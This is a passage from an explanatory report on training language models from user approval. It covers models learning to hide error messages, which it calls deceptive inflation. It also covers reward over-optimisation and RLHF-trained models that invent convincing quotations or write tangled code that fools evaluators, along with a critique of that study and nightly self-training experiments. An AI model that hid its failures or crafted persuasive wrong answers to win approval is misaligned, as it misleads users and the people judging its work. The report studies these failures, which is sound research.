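On some questions, f may exceed t. Suppose 60 percent of users believe the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, and every user approves only the answer they believe. Users then approve the true answer with probability t = 0.4 and the myth with probability f = 0.6, so a model that tells the truth with probability p has an expected approval of 0.6 − 0.2p. Approval is highest, at 0.6, when the model always repeats the myth, and falls to 0.4 when it always tells the truth. Training would therefore teach the myth even to a model that mostly told the truth at first.

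Collecting more verdicts or taking a majority vote would only reinforce the myth, and a method that estimated each user's reliability from their agreement with others would rate the 40 percent who know better as less reliable. The average rates may also look good. If one question in twenty has these rates and the rest have t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, then overall t is 0.875 and overall f is still 0.6, assuming the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question. The model's average accuracy could therefore rise even as it learned the myth.

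If the developer used the error rates for that particular question, the formula for the corrected reward would count approvals as evidence against an answer. But the developer would first have to know that most users are wrong about the question, and would then have little need for their verdicts.

### When dissatisfied users respond more often

Most users never give a verdict, and those who do may not be typical. If a share a of all users approve an answer, and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, then

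recorded approval = a / [a + k(1 − a)].

If 60 percent of users approve of an answer and dissatisfied users respond three times as often as satisfied ones, recorded approval is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 33 percent. The answer therefore looks like a failure even though most users liked it. But if the response ratio is the same for every answer, the ranking of answers doesn't change. An answer that 70 percent of users approve of would still rank higher, with a recorded approval of 44 percent.

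The ranking can fail when k varies between answers. Users who dislike a plain answer might respond three times as often as satisfied users, while those who doubt a confident answer might hesitate to object and respond just as often as satisfied users. A plain answer with 60 percent approval would again record 33 percent, and so rank below a confident answer with 50 percent approval, which would record 50 percent.

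Some developers count silence as a rejection, as Han and colleagues did with responses that received no heart. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missing labels as a special case of the random label errors that Natarajan and colleagues studied. If one satisfied user in ten responds, counting silence as rejection reduces t from 0.9 to 0.09 and f from 0.6 to 0.06. The gap shrinks but stays positive, so the ranking holds as long as satisfied users respond equally often to every answer. That condition failed at Meta, where responses containing a goodbye received extra hearts.

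### When users cannot see the errors

A chatbot may search the web or run programs without showing the user everything it finds. Users then judge the work by what appears on the screen, so a model can raise f by not showing its failures.

Suppose a chatbot installs software and succeeds half the time. Users approve 90 percent of successful installations, 10 percent of failures that show an error message, and 60 percent of failures that don't. If the chatbot shows its error messages, its overall approval rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. If it hides them, the rate is 0.75. Raising the success rate to 80 percent while still showing error messages would bring the approval rate to only 0.74. Training on approval would therefore reward hiding error messages slightly more than preventing most of the failures.

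Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a similar case, in which a system can add a short command that hides error messages. They compare the behaviour that looks best to people with the behaviour that is truly best. *Deceptive inflation* occurs when, compared with the truly best behaviour, the trained behaviour produces results that look better to people and that they overestimate more. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who worked on the paper, compares this to a child who sweeps dirt under the furniture when told to clean the house. The definition doesn't depend on the model's intentions, because training can find the behaviour by trial and error.

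People can also underestimate good work that they can't see. A system might then produce long logs that the user would rather not have, to prove that an installation succeeded. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means reducing people's underestimation in a way that harms the real goal. They proved that if no behaviour both looks best and is best, training will lead to deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person judging them.

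A developer who knows what users can see, and what they infer from it, can sometimes correct for errors in their verdicts. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary training had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the system still hid errors. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the system was suppressing error messages, so a developer can't tell from users' feedback whether they would object to the suppression.

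### Why stronger optimisation can lower quality

Persuasive wrong answers do little harm while they are rare, but selecting for high rewards can make them common. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers to a question are correct, 39 percent are plainly wrong, and 1 percent are wrong but persuasive. The reward model scores the persuasive errors highest and the plainly wrong answers lowest. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer is correct with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.39ⁿ, which is the chance that the sample contains no persuasive errors and at least one correct answer.

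| Answers sampled | Chosen answer is correct | Chosen answer is a persuasive error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 93.7% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 256 | 7.6% | 92.4% |

Mild selection using the reward model's scores helps a great deal because the model judges about 99 percent of the answers correctly, but strong selection picks out the 1 percent or so that it misjudges.

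Training with a KL penalty can follow the same pattern. It makes the probability of each answer proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward depends partly on an irrelevant feature, so it scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The table shows what happens if their starting probabilities are 50, 49 and 1 percent.

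| | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.552 | 0.748 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.833 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.621 | 0.874 |
| β = 0.005 | 0.630 | 0.639 |
| β = 0.002 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, training mainly replaces the mediocre answer with the best one. Once the mediocre answer has almost gone, the reward can rise further only if the worst answer replaces the best. (Amplification of this kind is also the basis of a 2026 theory by Shapira and colleagues of why training increases agreement with users, which *CriticHack* (2026) tests on robots.)

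Optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce the score from a more reliable one, which researchers call *reward over-optimisation*. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed this in 2023, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing the best of several answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

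In an experiment with legal questions, *Better Call Reward* (2026) found the decline very early in training. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The reward favoured answers that looked expert over answers that were right, though it was not based on users' verdicts.

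An imperfect reward doesn't always make the model worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the ranking intact, so even very strong selection does no harm. A uniform f is harmless for the same reason. Harm depends on whether the errors favour answers that the model can learn to produce more often.

Measuring t and f before training may not settle that, because the rates can change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic judge that had no reference answers and approved 32 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but 83 percent of a strong model's.

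## When approval rises and accuracy does not

Wen and colleagues measured human approval and correctness before and after one round of training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small models that learned nightly from simulated users' reactions, some for a year. In both studies, training on apparent approval could leave a model no more accurate, or much less accurate. But critics have since found that in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the model did not receive most of the text it needed to answer.

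### Training on imitations of human judgement

Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward based on people's judgements. Each question in their reading task, QuALITY, was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and write an argument for it. In their programming task, APPS, it had to write a Python program. They started from 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which they had fine-tuned on example solutions.

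The reading task used two rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model, trained to imitate people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The other came from a general reward model, trained to imitate users' votes from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena works like Search Arena, so this second reward is the study's closest to one based on users' verdicts. In the programming task, a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests.

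The researchers then recruited 35 readers through a freelancing website and 10 students who knew Python to judge the results, after a trial stage in which they dropped careless evaluators and readers who simply agreed with the model. For each task, the evaluators judged answers that the models gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which model had written them. Readers had three minutes to consult the passage, and the students had ten minutes to test the program. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50 percent confident that it was correct. Evaluators earned more for accurate judgements.

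| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong answers approved (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed; Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Together with the other two changes in that row, this implies that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong answers. The share of answers that were approved but wrong rose by about 9.3 points, compared with about 0.1 for those that were approved and right. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

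The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in f can't have come from the trained model failing on different, more deceptive questions. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase either. Between 71 and 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

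The models' errors were harder to spot after training. Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for instance by arguing for one option and then defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and one evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

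After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas before training they typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator despite passing only 26.8 percent of the official tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3 percent and did not fool the evaluator. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests instead of reading the code.

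As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same kinds of model with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, was therefore responsible for making wrong answers so much more convincing.

### The critique of the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticise Wen and colleagues' work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, which was first posted on LessWrong in December 2025 and later appeared among the blog posts of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They had planned to extend the work, but when they ran the code, they found that the trained reading models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The starting model already answered B 88.5 percent of the time. A model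 that always picks the same letter is right on about half of two-choice questions, so training can improve its arguments but can hardly change its accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing text. The code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage, before passing it to the model. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions. By GPT-4o's answers, 88.6 percent of the training stories did not, according to the longer version of their critique. The reward models were given none of the story when they scored an answer, so their scores could reflect whether an argument sounded convincing, but not whether it was true to the story.

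In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, although they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there.

They reran only the reading task with the general reward. With nearly the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2, limited to 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing and the reward model looked for verified quotations. This time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52 to about 50 percent.

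In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The near-chance accuracy shows how much the missing text limited what the model could learn. The lack of a decline fits less well with their claim that the missing text entirely caused the original pattern. The change of model or prompts must have mattered too, but they did not test the two separately.

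They also define the problem as rising reward with falling accuracy. If reward rises while accuracy stays flat, people could still be approving more wrong answers, but the study had no human evaluators to check this. They did not retrain models with the task-specific reward or on the programming task either.

In a reply printed with the critique, the original authors say that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who can't check a long article in limited time, as earlier experiments had done. They add that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they never prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the model to deceive people. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in those experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper doesn't mention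 the missing text. The second objection is not quite right for the reward models, because a table in the paper's appendix lists their inputs, and the story is not among them. But the main text calls the procedure standard, and few readers would infer from the table that the answers were scored without the story.

Both sides accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this is clearly true in theory and has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They doubt that the experiment measures how strong the effect is when developers use paid annotators and a sound training procedure.

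The flaw makes the experiment more relevant to training on users' verdicts in one respect. Like the librarian who approved an invented dissertation title, the reward model could judge an answer and its tone but had no source to check. The results from human evaluators also still hold. After training, people who could see the passage approved 65 or 70 percent of the wrong answers, so a model rewarded by a judge without access to the evidence can learn arguments that fool people who have it. The reading experiment can't show that training produces persuasion rather than accuracy when the model has a fair chance of being right. The programming experiment is better evidence for that, since most of its problem descriptions were complete, but nobody has repeated it with the limits removed.

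### Learning every night from accepted attempts

We can learn little from one round of training about a system that keeps updating itself. In Kongsilp's experiments, a small model attempted 30 new tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted in words to each attempt. A judge, which could be a fixed rule, a program or the model itself, decided which attempts to accept. Each night, fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the accepted attempts, and the updated model took on the next day's tasks. This training changed only a small set of added weights and also repeated the 150 most recent training examples. Regular exams tested the model on tasks it had never trained on.

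Kongsilp ran this loop 127 times, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Most runs were in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to search for and buy a product in response to a request. The exam score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the purchases match the requests. The untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model scored about 13.

The opening experiment compared several judges over two weeks. Its simulated user knew whether the purchase was right and reacted plainly.

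| Who accepted the attempts | What the judge could see | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | The true outcome | 63.2 |
| A fixed rule | The kind of reaction the user gave, always read correctly | 41.6 |
| The model | Its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
| The model | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | – | 14.2 |

Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. By day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but every one of these runs scored lower a week later. In a year-long version with the user's words, the average peaked at 52 around day 6 and was 5 at the end of the year. One run that learned from true outcomes for a year still scored 61. Kongsilp tried four designs for the added weights, including some meant to protect earlier learning, and none prevented the decline.

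The fixed rule accepted at most seven attempts per run in two weeks, because it counted only clear praise and the plain user said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. None of the accepted attempts was a failure, so f was zero, but t was very low. Three of the five runs still reached 54 to 61, and the other two stayed at 14 to 19. Learning was slow and uneven, as it was when automatic checkers rejected correct answers, but training on the few accepted attempts did no visible harm.

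### Three programs for reading users' reactions

A deployed system has no perfect rule for interpreting what users say. Kongsilp therefore built a separate small model, a reaction reader, that stayed fixed during each run so that the shopping model couldn't influence how it was judged. The reader's input included the user's request, next move and words, but not the result of the attempt. It scored each reaction 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part missed) or 0 (wrong), or labelled it unclear. Scores of 100 and 80 counted as acceptance, and the training loop ignored unclear reactions. If the reader classified a purchase as wrong, the shopping model could try once more with a hint, and a successful second attempt was used for training.

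| Version | Training data | How it reads a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,514 reactions, mostly the WildChat replies that Peng and colleagues had sorted by satisfaction | Gives one score |
| 2 | 47,800 reactions from six datasets and invented hard cases, labelled by a larger model | Gives one score |
| 3 | 44,746 reactions, including a new set of warm thanks after failures | Asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict, then scores it |

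Version 1 worked with the plain user in four of its five runs, which scored between 34 and 59 on day 14. The other run never accepted an attempt and scored 6. But when Kongsilp tried Version 1 on a user who politely thanked the assistant for trying and left to look elsewhere, it gave the full score with more than 90 percent confidence.

### Polite thanks for failed attempts

For the next experiments, Kongsilp made the simulated user more realistic. Another language model, Gemini, worded the user's reactions. The user could complain politely, settle for a product without enthusiasm, move on without comment or give up. If the shopping model bought nothing, the user gave up half the time.

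With version 2 of the reader, two of the five runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered. That night, each had trained on between one and three failed attempts that the user had ended politely. In one such attempt, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user said that was fine, thanked it for trying and left. The reader scored this reaction 100, so the model learned to imitate a failed attempt.

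A few such lessons could do so much damage because successes were rare at first. The untrained model bought something on only 19 percent of tasks in its first exam. If practice went similarly, about 24 of the first day's 30 attempts ended with nothing bought, and the user gave up after about 12 of them. Version 2 later misread 15.8 percent of recorded give-ups and polite complaints as success. At that rate, it would accept about two of the 12 failures on the first night, when a run had at most six lessons in all. Version 2 had looked accurate in earlier tests, where it misread only 2.9 percent of negative reactions as positive, but that was an average across all negative reactions, and the ones a weak shopping assistant receives most often are give-ups and polite complaints.

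The three collapsed runs couldn't easily recover, because a model that no longer buys anything produces only more failed attempts. Between 96 and 100 percent of what they learned came from such attempts. Kongsilp tried giving long attempts no more weight than short ones and waiting for at least five lessons before each update, but two of five runs still collapsed.

Version 3 misread only 1.0 percent of the recorded give-ups and polite complaints. The trade-off was that it recognised only 59 percent of plain acceptances, down from 70 percent for version 2. Four of five new runs with the realistic user scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

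This test of the new reader was not independent, because Kongsilp built version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers reaction. A larger model does not necessarily solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data classed about half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval, even though it had written them itself.

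### When accurate lessons were scarce

Kongsilp then extended the version 3 runs to 60 days. The four that had not collapsed declined steadily, to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Runs that learned from true outcomes still averaged 61.8. In a two-week test, learning from the reader's judgements would have looked almost as good as learning from true outcomes, but by day 60 it was no better than letting the model judge itself.

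False approvals don't readily explain this decline, because only 2 to 10 percent of the lessons in these four runs were failures. The runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in the runs that used true outcomes, because the reader accepted only 10 to 13 percent of the good attempts. Having so few lessons might explain the decline, although version 1 accepted even fewer attempts and its runs kept their gains for two weeks. Unlike the runs with true outcomes, the runs with a reader also learned from second attempts, using DPO to prefer the retry to the original failure. Kongsilp proposes limiting a run with true outcomes to two lessons a day, which would show whether having few lessons is enough to cause the decline.

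### Customers who could not see the outcome

The WebShop user always knew what the model had bought. In τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the customer sees only the conversation, not the database that holds the result. A customer who asks an agent to cancel all their flights may therefore believe it has done so when some bookings remain. Kongsilp had Qwen3 models practise on airline and retail requests for 30 days, using version 3 of the reader. The exams also included telecom requests, which the models never practised.

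Before training began, Kongsilp compared the reader's judgements with the true outcomes of 292 conversations. For retail requests, the reader inferred approval after 50 percent of the successes and 6 percent of the failures. For airline requests, it inferred approval after 6 percent of the successes and 30 percent of the failures. Training on the airline judgements should therefore make a model worse, because the false approval rate was five times the true approval rate. Some airline requests break the company's rules, so the agent should refuse them, and customers may be less likely to thank an agent that refuses. The customer could not see the database, so the agent did not have to hide its failures, as it would in deceptive inflation.

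In 80 percent of the conversations that the reader accepted during training, the agent had failed. The reader had usually interpreted the customers' reactions correctly. The customers were sincerely grateful, but they didn't know that the agent had failed. The table shows the share of exam tasks that the models completed on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three runs.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
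|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7B, reaction reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
| 0.6B, reaction reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

Across all the exam tasks, the larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 percent when it learned from customers' reactions, and from 23 to 13 percent when it learned only from true successes. About three-quarters of those successes were airline conversations, which may have narrowed the model's skills. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 percent is not statistically significant. The clearest evidence against training on customers' reactions comes from the airline tasks, where all three runs trained on true successes ended at 35 percent and the three trained on customers' reactions ended at 6, 0 and 0 percent.

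### How closely failed lessons predicted the final score

Kongsilp combined 97 two-week WebShop runs and found that those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. Without the runs that learned from true outcomes, it was −0.61.

Part of this relationship is circular, because failed lessons may lower a model's skill, and a model that has lost skill produces more failures for the judge to accept. Among runs in which the model judged itself, the share of failed lessons only weakly distinguished good results from bad ones.

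The first night gives a cleaner comparison because all the runs started with about the same skill. Of the 20 runs with a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or above. Other differences may have contributed, because Kongsilp did not randomly assign which runs learned from failed attempts, and the readers and simulated users differed between experiments. But an earlier collapse could not have caused runs to learn from failed attempts on the first night.

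The size of the effect may be specific to this task. Training in WebShop mainly taught the model to finish a purchase. When training used true outcomes as the judge, the share of exam tasks on which the model bought something rose from 19 to 99 percent, but the average quality of its purchases did not improve. A few examples of leaving without a purchase could undo that simple habit. Knowledge of thousands of separate facts might be less fragile, since a wrong lesson about one dissertation has little bearing on most others. Larger models might also judge themselves better or be less affected by a few bad examples, and real users may be more or less polite than simulated ones.

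### Conditions under which accuracy rose or fell

The table compares these experiments with the earlier one in which real people judged answers highlighted in a Wikipedia paragraph.

| Training signal | Could the source of the signal check the result? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real people's verdicts on highlighted answers | Yes, against the paragraph | Rose |
| QuALITY, general reward without the story | No | Stayed near chance |
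| QuALITY, general reward with the full story | Yes | Rose |
| WebShop reactions, polite thanks read as approval | Yes, but the reader misread the users | Collapsed in three of five runs |
| WebShop reactions, only clear verdicts accepted | Yes | Rose in four of five runs, then fell |
| Airline conversations, 1.7B model | No | Collapsed |

Accuracy rose only where the person or program producing the signal could check the answer against some evidence. Such evidence wasn't always enough, since the WebShop users knew the outcome and their reactions still misled the reader. The experiments also changed several things at once. In the QuALITY rerun, for example, the model and the reward model gained access to the story at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Giving the story only to the reward model would have achieved little, because the model needed it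 to answer.

Someone who asks a chatbot for an unfamiliar fact is more like the airline customer than the shopper. Nothing happens afterwards to reveal a mistake, so the user may sincerely thank the chatbot for a wrong answer. The airline experiment was extreme, though, because the reader inferred approval more often after failures than after successes. People in the studies of factual judgement usually approved correct answers at least slightly more often than wrong ones.

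How long training continues matters too. The gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues reported came from a fixed log of real users' replies, so they don't show what would happen over months of updates. In *SynAct* (2026), ten rounds of expert feedback caused little cumulative damage, but the feedback changed the agent's written instructions, not its weights. When the question-answering system learned from real people over nine rounds, its developers used questions with known answers as a safeguard, to choose which version to keep. Kongsilp's exams would have revealed the first-night collapses by the next morning, but the nightly loop didn't use them to restore the earlier model.

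## Why training on verdicts discourages hedging, and when it could encourage it

Training on verdicts can also change how readily a model expresses uncertainty. When a model doesn't have the answer to a question, it can guess, hedge or abstain, and training reinforces whichever gets the highest average reward. If the reward comes from a "correct" button, that is usually a confident guess, but some ways of turning users' reactions into rewards favour vague answers instead.

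### Why guessing beats abstaining

Suppose users' verdicts are accurate, and the developer gives a reward of 1 when a user presses "correct" and 0 otherwise. A guess that is right with probability p then earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues proved that under any test that gives credit only for right answers, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. They asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Under this reward, even a random date would score better on average than "I don't know", because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

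A follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how this kind of scoring penalizes caution. Four leading models answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model then answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent of the questions, but it also cut correct answers from 49 to 42 percent. The other three models also gave fewer correct answers. A developer who counted only correct answers would therefore reject a change that removed two-thirds of GPT-5's errors.

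If a wrong answer loses k points, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). With k = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and with k = 3, when it is more than 75 percent likely. A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average when k = 1 and loses 0.6 when k = 3.

The best penalty depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than misstating how much a lift can carry. They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust. When they did this with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still gave so many wrong answers that they scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. A click on a feedback button doesn't show how harmful an error would be, so unless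 the developer estimates this separately, trivia and medical questions get the same penalty.

### How users' mistakes shift the threshold

Real users approve many wrong answers, which makes guessing more attractive than it is in an exam. Answering then has a positive expected reward when the expected approval, f + (t − f)p, exceeds k/(1 + k), rather than when p does. The table compares accurate verdicts with the rates from the earlier examples, assuming that "I don't know" always earns 0.

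| Cost of a "wrong" click (k) | When answering pays, accurate verdicts | When answering pays, t = 0.9 and f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | Always |
| 1 | p above 50% | Always |
| 3 | p above 75% | p above 50% |
| 9 | p above 90% | Never |

At these rates, even an answer that is certain to be wrong wins approval 60 percent of the time, so a penalty of 1 doesn't deter guessing. A penalty of 9 deters every answer, because users reject one correct answer in ten, so even a model that is sure it is right only breaks even. To make the model answer whenever it is more than 75 percent likely to be right, the developer would need a penalty of about 4.7, and would have to know t and f to calculate it.

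Users can also approve or reject "I don't know". Let a be the share of users who approve of it, and let t and f be the shares who approve of correct and wrong answers. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, abstaining earns a higher expected reward than answering when the probability p that the answer is correct is below (a − f)/(t − f). With f at 0.6, this is possible only if more than 60 percent of users approve of "I don't know".

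That can happen when users see why the model abstained, as they could when Gao, Chen and colleagues showed them the source paragraph. But the librarian who asks for a dissertation title has nothing to check the reply against. If the chatbot replies "I don't know", she can't tell whether a better system would have known. "Correct" is also an odd label for a reply that contains no answer.

### When vague answers win

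The incentive reverses if the developer rewards every response that users don't mark as wrong. The table gives invented user reactions to three replies about the year of Kalai's dissertation. The model is fairly sure it was 2001.

| Reply | Users press "correct" | Users press "wrong" | Users press nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2001" | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| "In the early 2000s" | 20% | 3% | 77% |
| "I don't know" | 1% | 2% | 97% |

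The same user opinions can teach a model either to commit to an answer or to hedge, depending on how the developer scores replies that get no click. If only "correct" clicks earn a reward, the three replies earn 0.50, 0.20 and 0.01, so the model learns to name a year. If everything except a "wrong" click earns a reward, including no click, they earn 0.85, 0.97 and 0.98, so the model learns to say as little as possible.

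A vague answer is sometimes the best one available. If a model can narrow Kalai's birthday only to autumn, it should answer "in autumn" rather than invent a date. But the second rule rewards vagueness even when the model can reliably give the exact answer. If users mistakenly reject 5 percent of correct years, "in the early 2000s" gets more reward on average than the correct year.

Han and colleagues used something close to the first rule at Meta, counting a response without a heart as 0. Training that relies mainly on complaints is closer to the second. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that complaints far outnumber praise in users' replies. An answer that makes no definite claim gives users little to correct. They may still complain that it was useless, and if the developer counts that complaint as a rejection, this would limit how vague the model becomes.

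### How wording changes judgements of correctness

Cautious wording makes users less likely to mark a model's answers wrong only if they find fewer faults in cautious answers. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people reported more faults in cautious responses than in authoritative ones, even though the cautious responses contained fewer. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and had them summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample themselves for comparison.

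The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. But the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious ones. The researchers knew the study's purpose when they checked the responses, and the analysis excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5 to 24 percent under the cautious instruction. Even so, the result suggests that caution doesn't reliably prevent a model's answers from being marked wrong.

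An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to a user's verdict. People worked with an AI system, decided whether to accept each of its turns, and estimated whether it was correct. In one version, the researchers added hedges only to the 36 turns that were wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59 to 34 percent, and people's estimates of their correctness fell by 17 points. Acceptance of the correct, unhedged turns fell from 79 to 74 percent, which was not statistically significant.

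Accurate hedges thus doubled the gap between t and f, from 0.20 to 0.40, so a developer would learn much more from verdicts on a system that hedged this way. But training on those verdicts would remove the hedges, because users accepted wrong turns 59 percent of the time without a hedge and only 34 percent with one, and they did not accept correct turns any more often in exchange.

Misplaced hedges reduce acceptance even more. In another version, the system hedged based on its own estimate of its uncertainty, and 69 percent of its hedges fell on wrong turns. Acceptance dropped from 87 to 49 percent when it hedged on correct turns and from 57 to 41 percent when it hedged on wrong ones, though the second drop could be due to chance.

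If hedging lowers users' approval of both right and wrong answers, a plain answer gets more approval however confident the model is. Hedging can increase approval only if users forgive some errors that came with a warning. Suppose users can check the result, and they approve every right plain answer and no wrong ones, but 90 percent of right hedged answers and 30 percent of wrong hedged ones. If the model has probability p of being right, a plain answer is approved with probability p and a hedged one with probability 0.3 + 0.6p, so hedging gets more approval whenever p is below 75 percent. Users have more reason to forgive a wrong answer that came with a warning if the button is labelled "helpful" rather than "correct", since the answer may have been useful despite being wrong.

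### Hedges that help people but put them off

People can benefit from a hedge and still like the system less for it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other.

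| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Own answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Intention to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, and impersonal hedges on none. People in the first-person group agreed with the AI less often and were right more often, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. But they were less inclined to use the AI, and one participant complained that it was too non-committal to trust. Training on ratings or continued use could therefore remove the hedges that had made people more accurate.

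The hedges in this experiment were unrelated to whether an answer was right, so they can't have helped people by showing them which answers were wrong. Within the first-person group, people were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6 percent) as on answers with one (75.7 percent), which suggests that the hedges made them warier in general. The hedges also helped partly because the search engine was poor. People who worked without it were right 74.2 percent of the time.

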